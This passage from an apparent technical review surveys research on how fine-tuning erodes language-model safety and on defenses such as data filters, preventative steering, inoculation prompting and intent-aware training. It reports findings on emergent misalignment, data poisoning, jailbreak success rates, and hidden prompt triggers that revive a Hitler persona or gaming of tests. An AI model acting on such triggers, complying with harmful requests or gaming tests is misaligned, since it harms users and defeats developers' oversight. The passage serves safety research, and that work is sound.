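The developer supplies the trait's name and a short description, and an automated system writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector v is the model's average activation over answers that show the trait minus its average over answers that don't. Adding v to the activations makes the model show the trait, so the vector influences behavior as well as tracking it. Preventative steering, a defense from the same team, adds persona vectors during training.

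To screen data, they calculate the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

I(x, y) = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a is an activation at the layer where v was found, y is the training answer and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. This has the same form as the compliance score, with a trait in place of compliance.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the vector for evil is v = (0.6, 0.8). One training example is spiteful advice about a neighbor, with activation (3, 4), and the model's own, more considerate answer is at (2, 1). Their projections onto v are 5.0 and 2.0, a difference of 3.0. Another example is a villain's speech for a novel, at (4, 4), and the model's own version is at (4, 3.5). The speech has a higher projection than the advice, 5.6, but it exceeds the projection of the model's own version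 by only 0.4 because the model already writes villains similarly. A filter based only on the projections of the training answers would remove the speech first, although the advice is more likely to change the model.

Anthropic tested the method on datasets designed to produce bad traits, including one of wrong answers to math problems. Training on the wrong answers made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Trait changes after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the matching persona vectors, and a dataset's projection difference was a good predictor of which traits would appear.

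The team then applied the score to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Training on examples with a high projection difference for a trait produced more of that trait than training on random examples, while training on examples with a low difference usually produced less. This held even after another language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples did not look like a problem to a human reader either. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and examples in which the model answered a vague question without asking what the user meant encouraged hallucination.

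The method requires a developer to choose the trait in advance, so a screen for evil may miss obedience. The projection difference is also less reliable when the training data look very different from the trait. Kowal and colleagues took four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained the models. The projection difference worked well for extreme opinions and bad medical advice, where the text itself reads as malicious or careless. It did much worse for mistakes in mathematics, although training on them can also make a model evil.

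The mathematics of the method suggests why. An influence function estimates how giving one training example z slightly more weight would change some behavior φ:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the loss on that example and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Kowal and colleagues take φ to be the strength of the trait on a test question. They show that the projection difference follows from this formula, up to sign and scale, after some drastic simplifications. One replaces H with the identity matrix. Another does the same to the matrix that describes how a weight change caused by the training example affects the activations on the test question. That leaves out most of what connects a wrong sum to an evil answer about something else.

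Their own method, which keeps this information, gave the best results on all four datasets. It took about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to invert H, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference. An even simpler score, vᵀa(x, y), took 57 seconds but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes.

### Gradient-based sample selection: a filter built on forgetting

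A developer can remove training data without accepting the learned-compliance account. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, remove examples because they believe fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained state. They argue that an aligned model tends to revert in this way because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. They expect the examples with the largest gradients to contribute most to this effect.

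For every batch of training examples, their method drops those whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then calculates the length of each remaining example's gradient,

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖,

and trains only on the examples closest to the median, normally a fifth of the batch. The method never checks what an example teaches.

They trained three models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, averaged over the four stages and three runs:

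| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Results varied widely between stages. For Llama, the standard deviation with gradient-based selection was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average. The method still beat random selection in all three models, and average task performance was about the same as or better than with ordinary training.

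Bach and colleagues found some evidence that the damage is a return to the pretrained model. They trained separate models on the 20% of Dolly with the largest gradients and the 20% with gradients closest to the median. The large-gradient examples left Qwen2.5 closer to the pretrained model's output probabilities (a KL divergence of 0.14, versus 0.18 for the median examples) and further from the aligned model's (0.25 versus 0.17). Llama moved in the same directions but stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. The researchers also checked whether large gradients point back toward the pretrained weights, but found only modest correlations, and only in the last layer.

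They also argue that the type of example matters more than the size of the gradient, because limiting gradient size without removing any examples lowered the ASR only to 31.2% in Qwen2.5. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because their optimizer, AdamW, already rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking all the gradients has little effect on the updates.

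The Dolly examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, and many of them were classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Aligned models tend to answer at length, so they assign a low probability to a one-word answer, which produces a large gradient. *DataShield* rates the same kinds of example as the safest in Dolly and removes long, open-ended answers. The two studies would remove nearly opposite parts of Dolly, even though both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Llama Guard judge the answers.

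Both studies could be right if Dolly's short answers do damage by forcing large changes to the weights and its long ones by teaching the model to go along with whatever the user wants. The studies also used different training settings and test questions, which could explain the disagreement, and neither tested the other's ranking. For now, a developer can't treat either kind of example as safe in general.

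Another result from Li and colleagues supports the idea that form matters. They used a language model to rewrite the answers in a medical dataset as structured lists with the same meaning. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 4.5% of harmful questions after training on the rewritten answers, compared with 15.3% after training on the originals. Most of their other comparisons showed the same effect, though one Qwen2 model became slightly less safe. A filter based on meaning should treat the two versions alike, but a gradient filter could tell them apart if the lists are closer to how the aligned model already writes.

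### ForgetFilter: forgetting as a test for harm

ForgetFilter assumes that the data teach the model something bad, although its name refers to forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of useful tasks, safe examples and unsafe ones. They then trained the models on safe examples only and tracked what the models forgot. The larger models forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the rest, probably because the unsafe examples conflicted directly with the new data. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with about 330 million parameters, forgot all types at a similar rate.

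The filter turns this difference into a test. The developer trains a copy of the aligned model on all the data, and then trains that copy for 1,000 steps on safe examples. For each original example, the forgetting rate is

r(x, y) = s(answer before safety training, y) − s(answer after it, y),

where s measures how many words the model's answer shares with the training answer y. If the overlap falls from 0.9 to 0.3, then r is 0.6. The developer removes every example with r above 0.1, discards the copy, and trains the aligned model on what remains.

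Here the model forgets unsafe examples during later safety training, whereas the forgetting account is about the model losing its refusals during fine-tuning. An example can fail this test only if the model has learned something from it that safety training then undoes.

When half of the data were unsafe, ForgetFilter identified biased examples with an F1 score of 90.6%, toxic ones with 84.7% and harmful conversations with 72.2%. F1 combines the share of unsafe examples that a filter flags with the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. ForgetFilter also protected LLaMA-7B better than replay, which mixes safe examples into the training data. On a scale where 0 means no preference for stereotypes, the model's bias score was 0.57 after ordinary training, 0.41 with replay and 0.08 with ForgetFilter. Safety training after ordinary training lowered the bias score to 0.01, but it also lowered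 the model's score on ordinary reading questions from 82.4% to 75.7%. With ForgetFilter, the reading score was 83.1%.

The researchers also alternated between training on unsafe and safe data several times. Each time the unsafe data returned, the model became biased again almost immediately, and the bias grew over the rounds. Safety training had evidently hidden what the model learned without erasing it, which is a good reason to remove unsafe examples before training. But the filter finds only the kinds of harm that the safe examples cover. When the safe examples came from a different area of safety, the model forgot unsafe and useful examples at about the same rate.

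### When removing examples does little

Filtering is least useful when no example does much more damage than the others. Suppose that 1,000 harmless examples together weaken refusal by 1,000 units, and a filter removes 200 of them. If 50 examples cause 800 units of the damage and the rest cause equal shares of the remainder, a perfect filter leaves about 170 units. If every example causes one unit, as we might expect when the damage comes from ordinary movement of the weights, a perfect filter leaves 800.

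*DataShield*'s results fall between these extremes. Removing the top fifth undid 86% of the rise in ASR for Llama-3 on Alpaca but only 29% on Dolly, and between 39% and 67% in the other four cases. The ASR isn't proportional to the underlying damage, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest that some harmless examples do much more damage than others, but that the remaining examples together still do substantial damage.

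The same problem can arise when harm is clearly learned. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of general questions. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because earlier work found that harmless versions of such datasets don't produce comparable misalignment. The team used influence functions to estimate how much each example contributed to the bad behavior, removed some of the data and trained new models on the rest:

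| Data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Some examples were more harmful than others. Models trained on only the most influential tenth were about 20 points more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth were about 20 points less misaligned. But filtering still achieved little, because any realistic filter leaves more than 5% of the data, and a random 5% produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

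Paulo and colleagues got better results from a content filter when the dataset mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate as much as filtering with influence functions did. On the purely bad dataset, WildGuard labeled every example unsafe, and removing the fifth of examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. Filters for learned harm therefore seem to need a mixed dataset, with enough harmless data to train on after filtering.

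A ranking made with one model is also only a rough guide for another. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores had less effect than filtering it with OLMo's own, so a company that switches to a new model should probably score its data again.

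A developer can't tell from a single filtering run whether the damage is spread evenly across the data, because training on fewer examples may itself lower the ASR. The developer also has to train a second model with the same number of examples removed at random and compare the two. If they are equally unsafe, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Harmless mathematics data that raise the ASR would be hard for any of these filters to deal with, since thousands of similar word problems would remain after the highest-scoring ones were removed.

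## Supplying the bad trait or the purpose during training

Filtering can do little when nearly every example is bad, as with the career advice that Paulo and colleagues used. A developer may also want to keep bad examples because they teach something useful. Insecure programs, for example, still teach a model to program. The developer can instead keep every example and change what the model has to learn from it.

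Fine-tuning on bad answers can give a model a worse character because a worse character makes those answers more probable. If something else already makes them probable, fitting them requires less change to the weights. The developer adds this other influence during training and removes it when deploying the model.

Suppose that the training answers fit best when some bad trait has strength 1. The weights supply an amount w of the trait, and the outside source supplies s. The loss is then

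L(w) = ½k(w + s − 1)²,

where k measures how hard the data press for the trait. Training ends at w = 1 − s. With no outside source, the weights supply the whole trait. With s = 1 they have no reason to move, and with s = 1.5 they move to −0.5, away from the trait. Once the developer removes the source, only w remains. The result doesn't depend on k, whereas a penalty gives way when the data press harder. But the developer has to know which trait to supply and roughly how much of it.

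The idea therefore assumes the learned-compliance account, in the broad sense that includes malice. If a mathematics tutor loses its refusals as a side effect of learning arithmetic, this defense does not prevent the loss, because the word problems show no bad trait for a developer to supply.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the trait inside the network. The developer takes the persona vector e for a trait, the same difference between average activations that Anthropic uses to screen data, and adds it to the activation h at one layer throughout training:

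h̃ = h + α e,

where α sets the strength. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the addition forces the weights to shift away from the trait to compensate. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, say instead that the weights never need to encode the trait. In the example above, these descriptions correspond to s above 1 and s close to 1.

The method's designers recommended it because it preserves general knowledge, but they had not measured refusals. Tang and colleagues measured them in November 2026. They trained three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the traits from 4–34% in the original models to at least 89%. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench and how much of the trait remained, both without steering and at the greatest strength.

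| Trait and model | ASR, no steering | ASR, strongest steering | Trait, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

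Steering suppressed the traits only partly, and the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Much of the damage that steering prevented probably came from the hallucination data, since the same Llama model had an ASR of 61% after training on that data and only 8% after training on sycophancy. Perhaps the hallucination data taught the models to answer any request, and the vector supplied part of that habit, but the study didn't test this.

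The effect of sycophancy steering depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, the attack success rate on HarmBench stayed the same, while compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed with any amount of steering, so they did not reveal these shifts. Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences hard to interpret.

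How well steering works also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding an evil trait in this setting can stop the model from learning the task at all. This is probably because a model steered toward malice rarely writes an answer worth rewarding.

### Inoculation prompting

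Inoculation prompting supplies the bad trait through a written instruction. The developer adds a request for the bad behavior to every training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request after training. The request often goes in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Two teams developed the method separately and published it in October 2025 under the same main title.

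*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) begins with a harmless case. The researchers rewrote solutions to GSM8K problems in capitalized Spanish, and models trained on them in the ordinary way learned both traits. A Qwen model trained with an added instruction to speak Spanish replied in capitalized English 75% of the time when later asked for concise answers, with no mention of language. A second model, trained on the same answers with an instruction to use capitals, replied in normally capitalized Spanish 96% of the time.

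This may be because the gradient pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters remain unlikely, so the model still has to learn them.

Tan and colleagues then used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code and in models trained on answers that cheat at their assigned task. It also worked on a dataset of harmless statements in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also produced some misalignment. The instruction blocked the broader change of character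 but not the narrow skill, since models inoculated while training on insecure code still wrote insecure code afterward.

Changing the prompt between training and use isn't enough to produce this effect, because the prompt's meaning also matters. The team tested a sentence that closely resembled a working inoculation but didn't mention flawed code, and it had no effect. In a more direct test, they first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and afterwards Bob still spoke Spanish. Without the first stage, the model hadn't learned that "You are Alice" could account for German answers, and the same training made Bob speak German too.

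However, an instruction's meaning doesn't fully explain its effect. In another experiment, fine-tuning made a model fond of owls. An instruction during training to hate owls prevented this just as effectively as an instruction to love them, but an instruction to love birds did not.

In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen base model only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. Two of their four inoculation instructions produced models that solved more problems correctly than the base model had. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics tutor, abuse in replies to online posts, and reliance on a false rule for rating restaurant reviews. On data without the bad behavior, inoculation did not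 significantly harm task performance, though in one case it made the model worse at following general instructions.

Wichers and colleagues also suggest choosing the instruction by trying several on the model before training and keeping the one that produces the most bad behavior. In four of five cases, how much bad behavior an instruction produced correlated with how well it inoculated, at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained base model cheat, so the method could not rank them. The effect of wording is hard to foresee. For example, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it were.

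### Inoculation does not protect refusals

An inoculated example pairs an instruction to misbehave with an answer that obeys it. Under the learned-compliance account, such examples can themselves teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Tan and colleagues expected this to weaken refusals somewhat. On a standard set of harmful requests, their inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than models trained on the same insecure code without inoculation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

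Wichers and colleagues had mixed results with inoculation, which made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked for it. One of these, a Qwen2.5 base model, also complied more often with harmful requests in general, while two other models complied slightly less. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusal to the training data, and Tan and colleagues suggest inoculating before safety training. Both remedies assume that inoculation does not protect refusals. A model can still respond decently to innocent questions after it stops refusing harmful requests, which is the reverse of the malicious model that refuses to help with crimes.

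### A good reason for the same code

A developer can also account for a bad-looking answer by giving the user a good purpose, whereas an inoculation prompt tells the assistant to be malicious. For example, if the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, a decent assistant has a reason to write it, so the answer no longer implies anything bad about the assistant.

This would explain why Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment on their test questions when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching. They kept the insecure programs and changed only the requests, stating a legitimate purpose in varied wording. As another control, they paired the original requests with secure code, and the models didn't become broadly misaligned then either.

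Tan and colleagues argue that the stated purpose acts as an inoculation, citing their finding that models trained with the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without them. They also asked the test questions after a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, and a small share of the answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. Some of the bad character had therefore survived, although the original tests did not detect it.

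### Misbehavior behind a trigger

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examines bad behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data or its framing. The behavior that returns is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment, but a developer who asks only standard questions won't see it.

They retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times. With standard prompts, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original study. When the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either kind of prompt. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The 7.1% rate is still far below the roughly 50% that Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code without a stated purpose, so stating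 the purpose still prevented most of the misalignment.

System prompts triggered misalignment more easily in inoculated models. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and then tested it with other system prompts. Harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced substantial misalignment, and prompts that encouraged political incorrectness produced more. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

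Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could bring the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favorite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine did so nearly every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

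These results varied widely. With the prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. Misalignment on general questions changed much less than the rate of claiming to be Hitler. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was present at the test.

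An extension of the one-trait example suggests how such triggers could arise. The weights can supply a trait everywhere, by an amount w, or only when the prompt has the features of the inoculation, by an amount c. Every training prompt has those features, so the loss becomes

L(w, c) = ½k(w + c + s − 1)²,

which has the same slope for both amounts. If the instruction supplies s = 0.6, w and c each grow to 0.2. The finished model shows the trait at strength 0.2 without the instruction and at full strength with it. An innocent prompt that merely resembles the instruction supplies no s but can set off c, which gives 0.4.

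On this view, two prompts resemble each other when they share internal features in the model, which they can do even if their meanings are opposite. For example, a prompt that tells the model never to adopt an unexpected character still mentions one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this view, finding that similarity in activations is a better predictor than text similarity of which prompts revive the behavior.

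In the example, c should also shrink if the instruction accounts for more of each answer. One way to arrange this is to train the model on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. When they restored the instruction and asked their usual test questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Innocent and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training on its own outputs also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen one.

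Adding written reasoning reduced the problem further. A DeepSeek model trained on another model's wrong answers gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of the questions when the instruction was present. The figure was 3.1% when the answers came from a version of that other model that reasoned before replying, and the training data included the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But training on only the final answers from the reasoning version gave 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the text of the reasoning.

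These findings matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues note that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. That training uses the model's own outputs and includes reasoning, both of which weakened triggers in the smaller experiments. The behavior involved, gaming a test, is also less closely tied to malice than a Nazi persona is. But Anthropic's evaluations left out the inoculation prompt, so the reported reduction does not show how the models would behave with it.

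### Training away the trigger

A developer who used inoculation already knows one strong trigger, because the developer wrote it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use that knowledge in a second round of training. They take the inoculated model, record its answers to ordinary prompts without the inoculation, and then train it to give the same answers when the inoculation is present:

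L(θ) = −E log p_θ(y | instruction, x), with y drawn from the inoculated model given x alone.

In the example with two amounts, this pushes c toward −s, so that the instruction no longer changes the model's behavior. Gautam and colleagues tried it on three models with three harmful datasets. Misalignment fell to nearly zero with the inoculation prompt restored and stayed near zero without it. Paraphrases and indirect references to the persona also produced less misalignment than in the comparison models, although the method trained only against the original wording.

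Each evaluation used eight questions with five answers each. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time would give no misaligned answer in nearly half of such tests, so "nearly zero" does not rule out rare failures. The method also uses the inoculated model's ordinary behavior as its standard, much as score matching uses the aligned model. If the inoculation failed to keep a bad habit out of that behavior, consistency training would reinforce the habit.

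*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports another way to weaken the triggers. Combining inoculation with training examples in which the model describes itself reduced misalignment on prompts similar in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

Another response is to inoculate with a word that no ordinary prompt contains. The developer first has to teach the model what the word means, because a meaningless prompt doesn't inoculate. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) do this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that may behave unsafely in a special quarantine mode, named by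 the new token, and behave well everywhere else.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in this mode. Some versions of the advice were in German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose or verse. These styles carried over to ordinary use to varying degrees, but much of the bad behavior did not. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers, first to new requests for advice and then on six broader tests. The cues use ordinary English words and never the new token.

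| Model and test prompt | Requests for advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Midtraining, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Midtraining more than halved misalignment with a plain prompt, but including the word "quarantine" in the prompt reversed nearly all of that reduction. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, none of these cues had produced more than 2% misalignment. The private token failed to confine the behavior to prompts that contained it, probably because the model had learned the token's meaning from documents full of ordinary words for confinement and testing.

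Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining on requests for advice and about as well on the broader tests. Midtraining was also hard to tune. It worked best with about 300 million tokens of documents, and with 1.8 billion the misalignment rates rose to 38% and 26%. The same recipe did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. In reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice, midtraining on the broadest set of documents kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the training also rewarded following formatting instructions.

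### Stating the user's intent before answering

The educational-code experiment put the user's purpose into the prompt, but a model could instead learn to infer it. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) introduces *Intent-FT*, which trains a model to write down what the user is trying to achieve before answering.

The training set contains only 100 harmful requests, disguised, for example, as fiction or role-play, and 500 harmless ones. A stronger model wrote a statement of intent for each request, followed by a safe answer if the request was harmful and a helpful answer if it was not. The statements do not label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. After training, the developer ends every request with a marker that prompts the model to begin with the statement. The model works the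 same way in training and in use, so the method avoids the mismatch between the two that inoculation depends on.

Yeo and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They mixed ten safety examples into this data for every defense, and for Intent-FT those examples included statements of intent. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the top harmfulness score of 10.

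| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR after harmful fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
| Earlier training on plain refusals | 60% | 65% |
| Prompt asking for intent, no training | 62% | 54% |
| Secret phrase linked to refusal | 1% | 11% |
| Intent-FT | 0% | 0% |

Ten safety examples were not enough by themselves, since the models trained earlier on plain refusals also received them. Asking the model for the user's intent wasn't enough either. Yeo and colleagues found that, after harmful fine-tuning, a model with only that prompt could correctly identify a harmful purpose and then help with it anyway. Recognizing a harmful purpose doesn't stop a model that has learned to comply unless it has also learned to refuse when it finds one.

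Intent-FT adds a new safeguard but does not counter the compliance that the harmful examples teach. Unlike an inoculation prompt, it gives no explanation for the compliant answers, so they still train the model to comply. The safeguard seems to survive because the marker changes how the model begins its response. Harmful fine-tuning changed output probabilities most at the first few tokens, on which refusals mostly depend. With Intent-FT, those tokens are part of a statement of intent, and the ten safety examples show the model what should follow it.

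The secret-phrase defense gives some support to this reading. During fine-tuning, the developer links a phrase that only they know with refusals, then adds it to every request when the model is in use. This did nearly as well in Llama without any statement of intent, so much of the protection may come from a fixed cue that the harmful examples lack. If so, the fine-tuned model's behavior is conditional, and the developer's cue triggers the safe behavior. The defense protects only a service in which the developer controls the prompt, because a user who runs the model independently can leave the phrase out.

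The secret phrase was far less useful against disguised requests, where the model has to recognize a harmful purpose. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded on 96% of requests to the Llama model with the secret phrase and on 19% with Intent-FT. After Intent-FT, Llama also refused fewer harmless requests that look harmful, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 2.2 points. But an attacker who could change the model's activations directly still succeeded in many cases.

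Statements of intent can also improve safety classifiers outside the model. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) found that these classifiers became more accurate after training on 1,724 human-written descriptions of what users wanted.

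## Defenses against forgetting when the data teach harm

If the reasoning so far is right, a defense that assumes forgetting should work well on harmless data and weaken as more of the data contradict safety training.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this contradiction as the cosine between the gradients of the user's loss and a safety loss, which is negative when the two conflict. With harmless data the cosine was 0.02. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, −0.09 when half were, and −0.16 when all were. Only the harmful examples pushed steadily against safety, though harmless data can still do damage at a cosine near zero, through curvature or many small conflicts that add up.

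### The same tasks with and without poison

*Unforgotten Safety* fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B separately on GSM8K, Python programming, and SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Each task had a harmless and a poisoned version. In the poisoned version, harmful requests with harmful answers from BeaverTails replaced a tenth of the examples, so the poisoned GSM8K run contained 500 harmful examples and 4,500 word problems. Methods that need safety examples received a buffer of them equal to 5% of the task data. The ASR is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

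Three of the methods are new here. MagMax merges the safety-trained model with the fine-tuned one by keeping, for each weight, the larger change from its pretrained value. Refresh learning replays stored refusals but unlearns a little before each update. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and on the user's data, with a penalty on how far the weights move. The table gives the ASR, with a dash where the researchers reported no result.

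| Method | GSM8K, harmless | GSM8K, 10% poison | SST2, harmless | SST2, 10% poison | Code, harmless | Code, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 6.2% | 78.3% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | – | 1.6% | – | 8.7% | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | – | 2.2% | – | 9.3% | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
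| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.6% | 15.0% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | – | 0.2% | – | 0.0% | – |
| Safety examples mixed in | – | 5.8% | – | 6.4% | – | 7.2% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | – | 6.6% | – | 1.2% |
| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4% | – | 72.4% | – | 35.5% |

On harmless data, every defense lowered the ASR, and most brought it close to zero with a modest loss in task performance. A-GEM, for example, solved 22.6% of the mathematics problems, about two points less than ordinary training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was the exception. It left most of the safety damage from GSM8K in place, and it restricted learning too much on the programming task, where the score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Other methods that assume forgetting prevented the safety loss on GSM8K, so the problem is probably EWC's estimates or settings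 rather than that assumption. The researchers dropped EWC before the poisoned runs, so the study can't show how well penalties on the weights themselves work against harmful data.

SST2 is the clearest test of poisoning because the harmful examples caused nearly all of the damage in the poisoned run. Film reviews alone raised the ASR only to 6.2%. Poisoning raised the ASR from 1.6% to 15.0% with A-GEM and from 0.7% to 5.9% with replay. Both defenses weakened, as predicted, but still prevented most of the damage.

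SafeLoRA's results follow the prediction more closely. It lowered the ASR by about two thirds on GSM8K, where harmless data caused most of the damage, and by 59% on code, where harmless data accounted for roughly half of the final ASR. On SST2, where the poisoned data caused nearly all the damage, the ASR fell by only 8%. This is what one would expect if the projection can undo the side effects of fine-tuning but not learned compliance, though three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways.

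### More poison

The researchers then raised the poison ratio on GSM8K for the three methods that had done best:

| Method | No poison | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Learning without forgetting collapsed between 10% and 20%. The researchers suggest that a model has trouble matching a teacher when its training data differ greatly from the teacher's. A simpler reason is that the method penalizes differences from the teacher only on the user's data, where the harmful examples train the model to differ. If their effect is strong enough, it outweighs the penalty.

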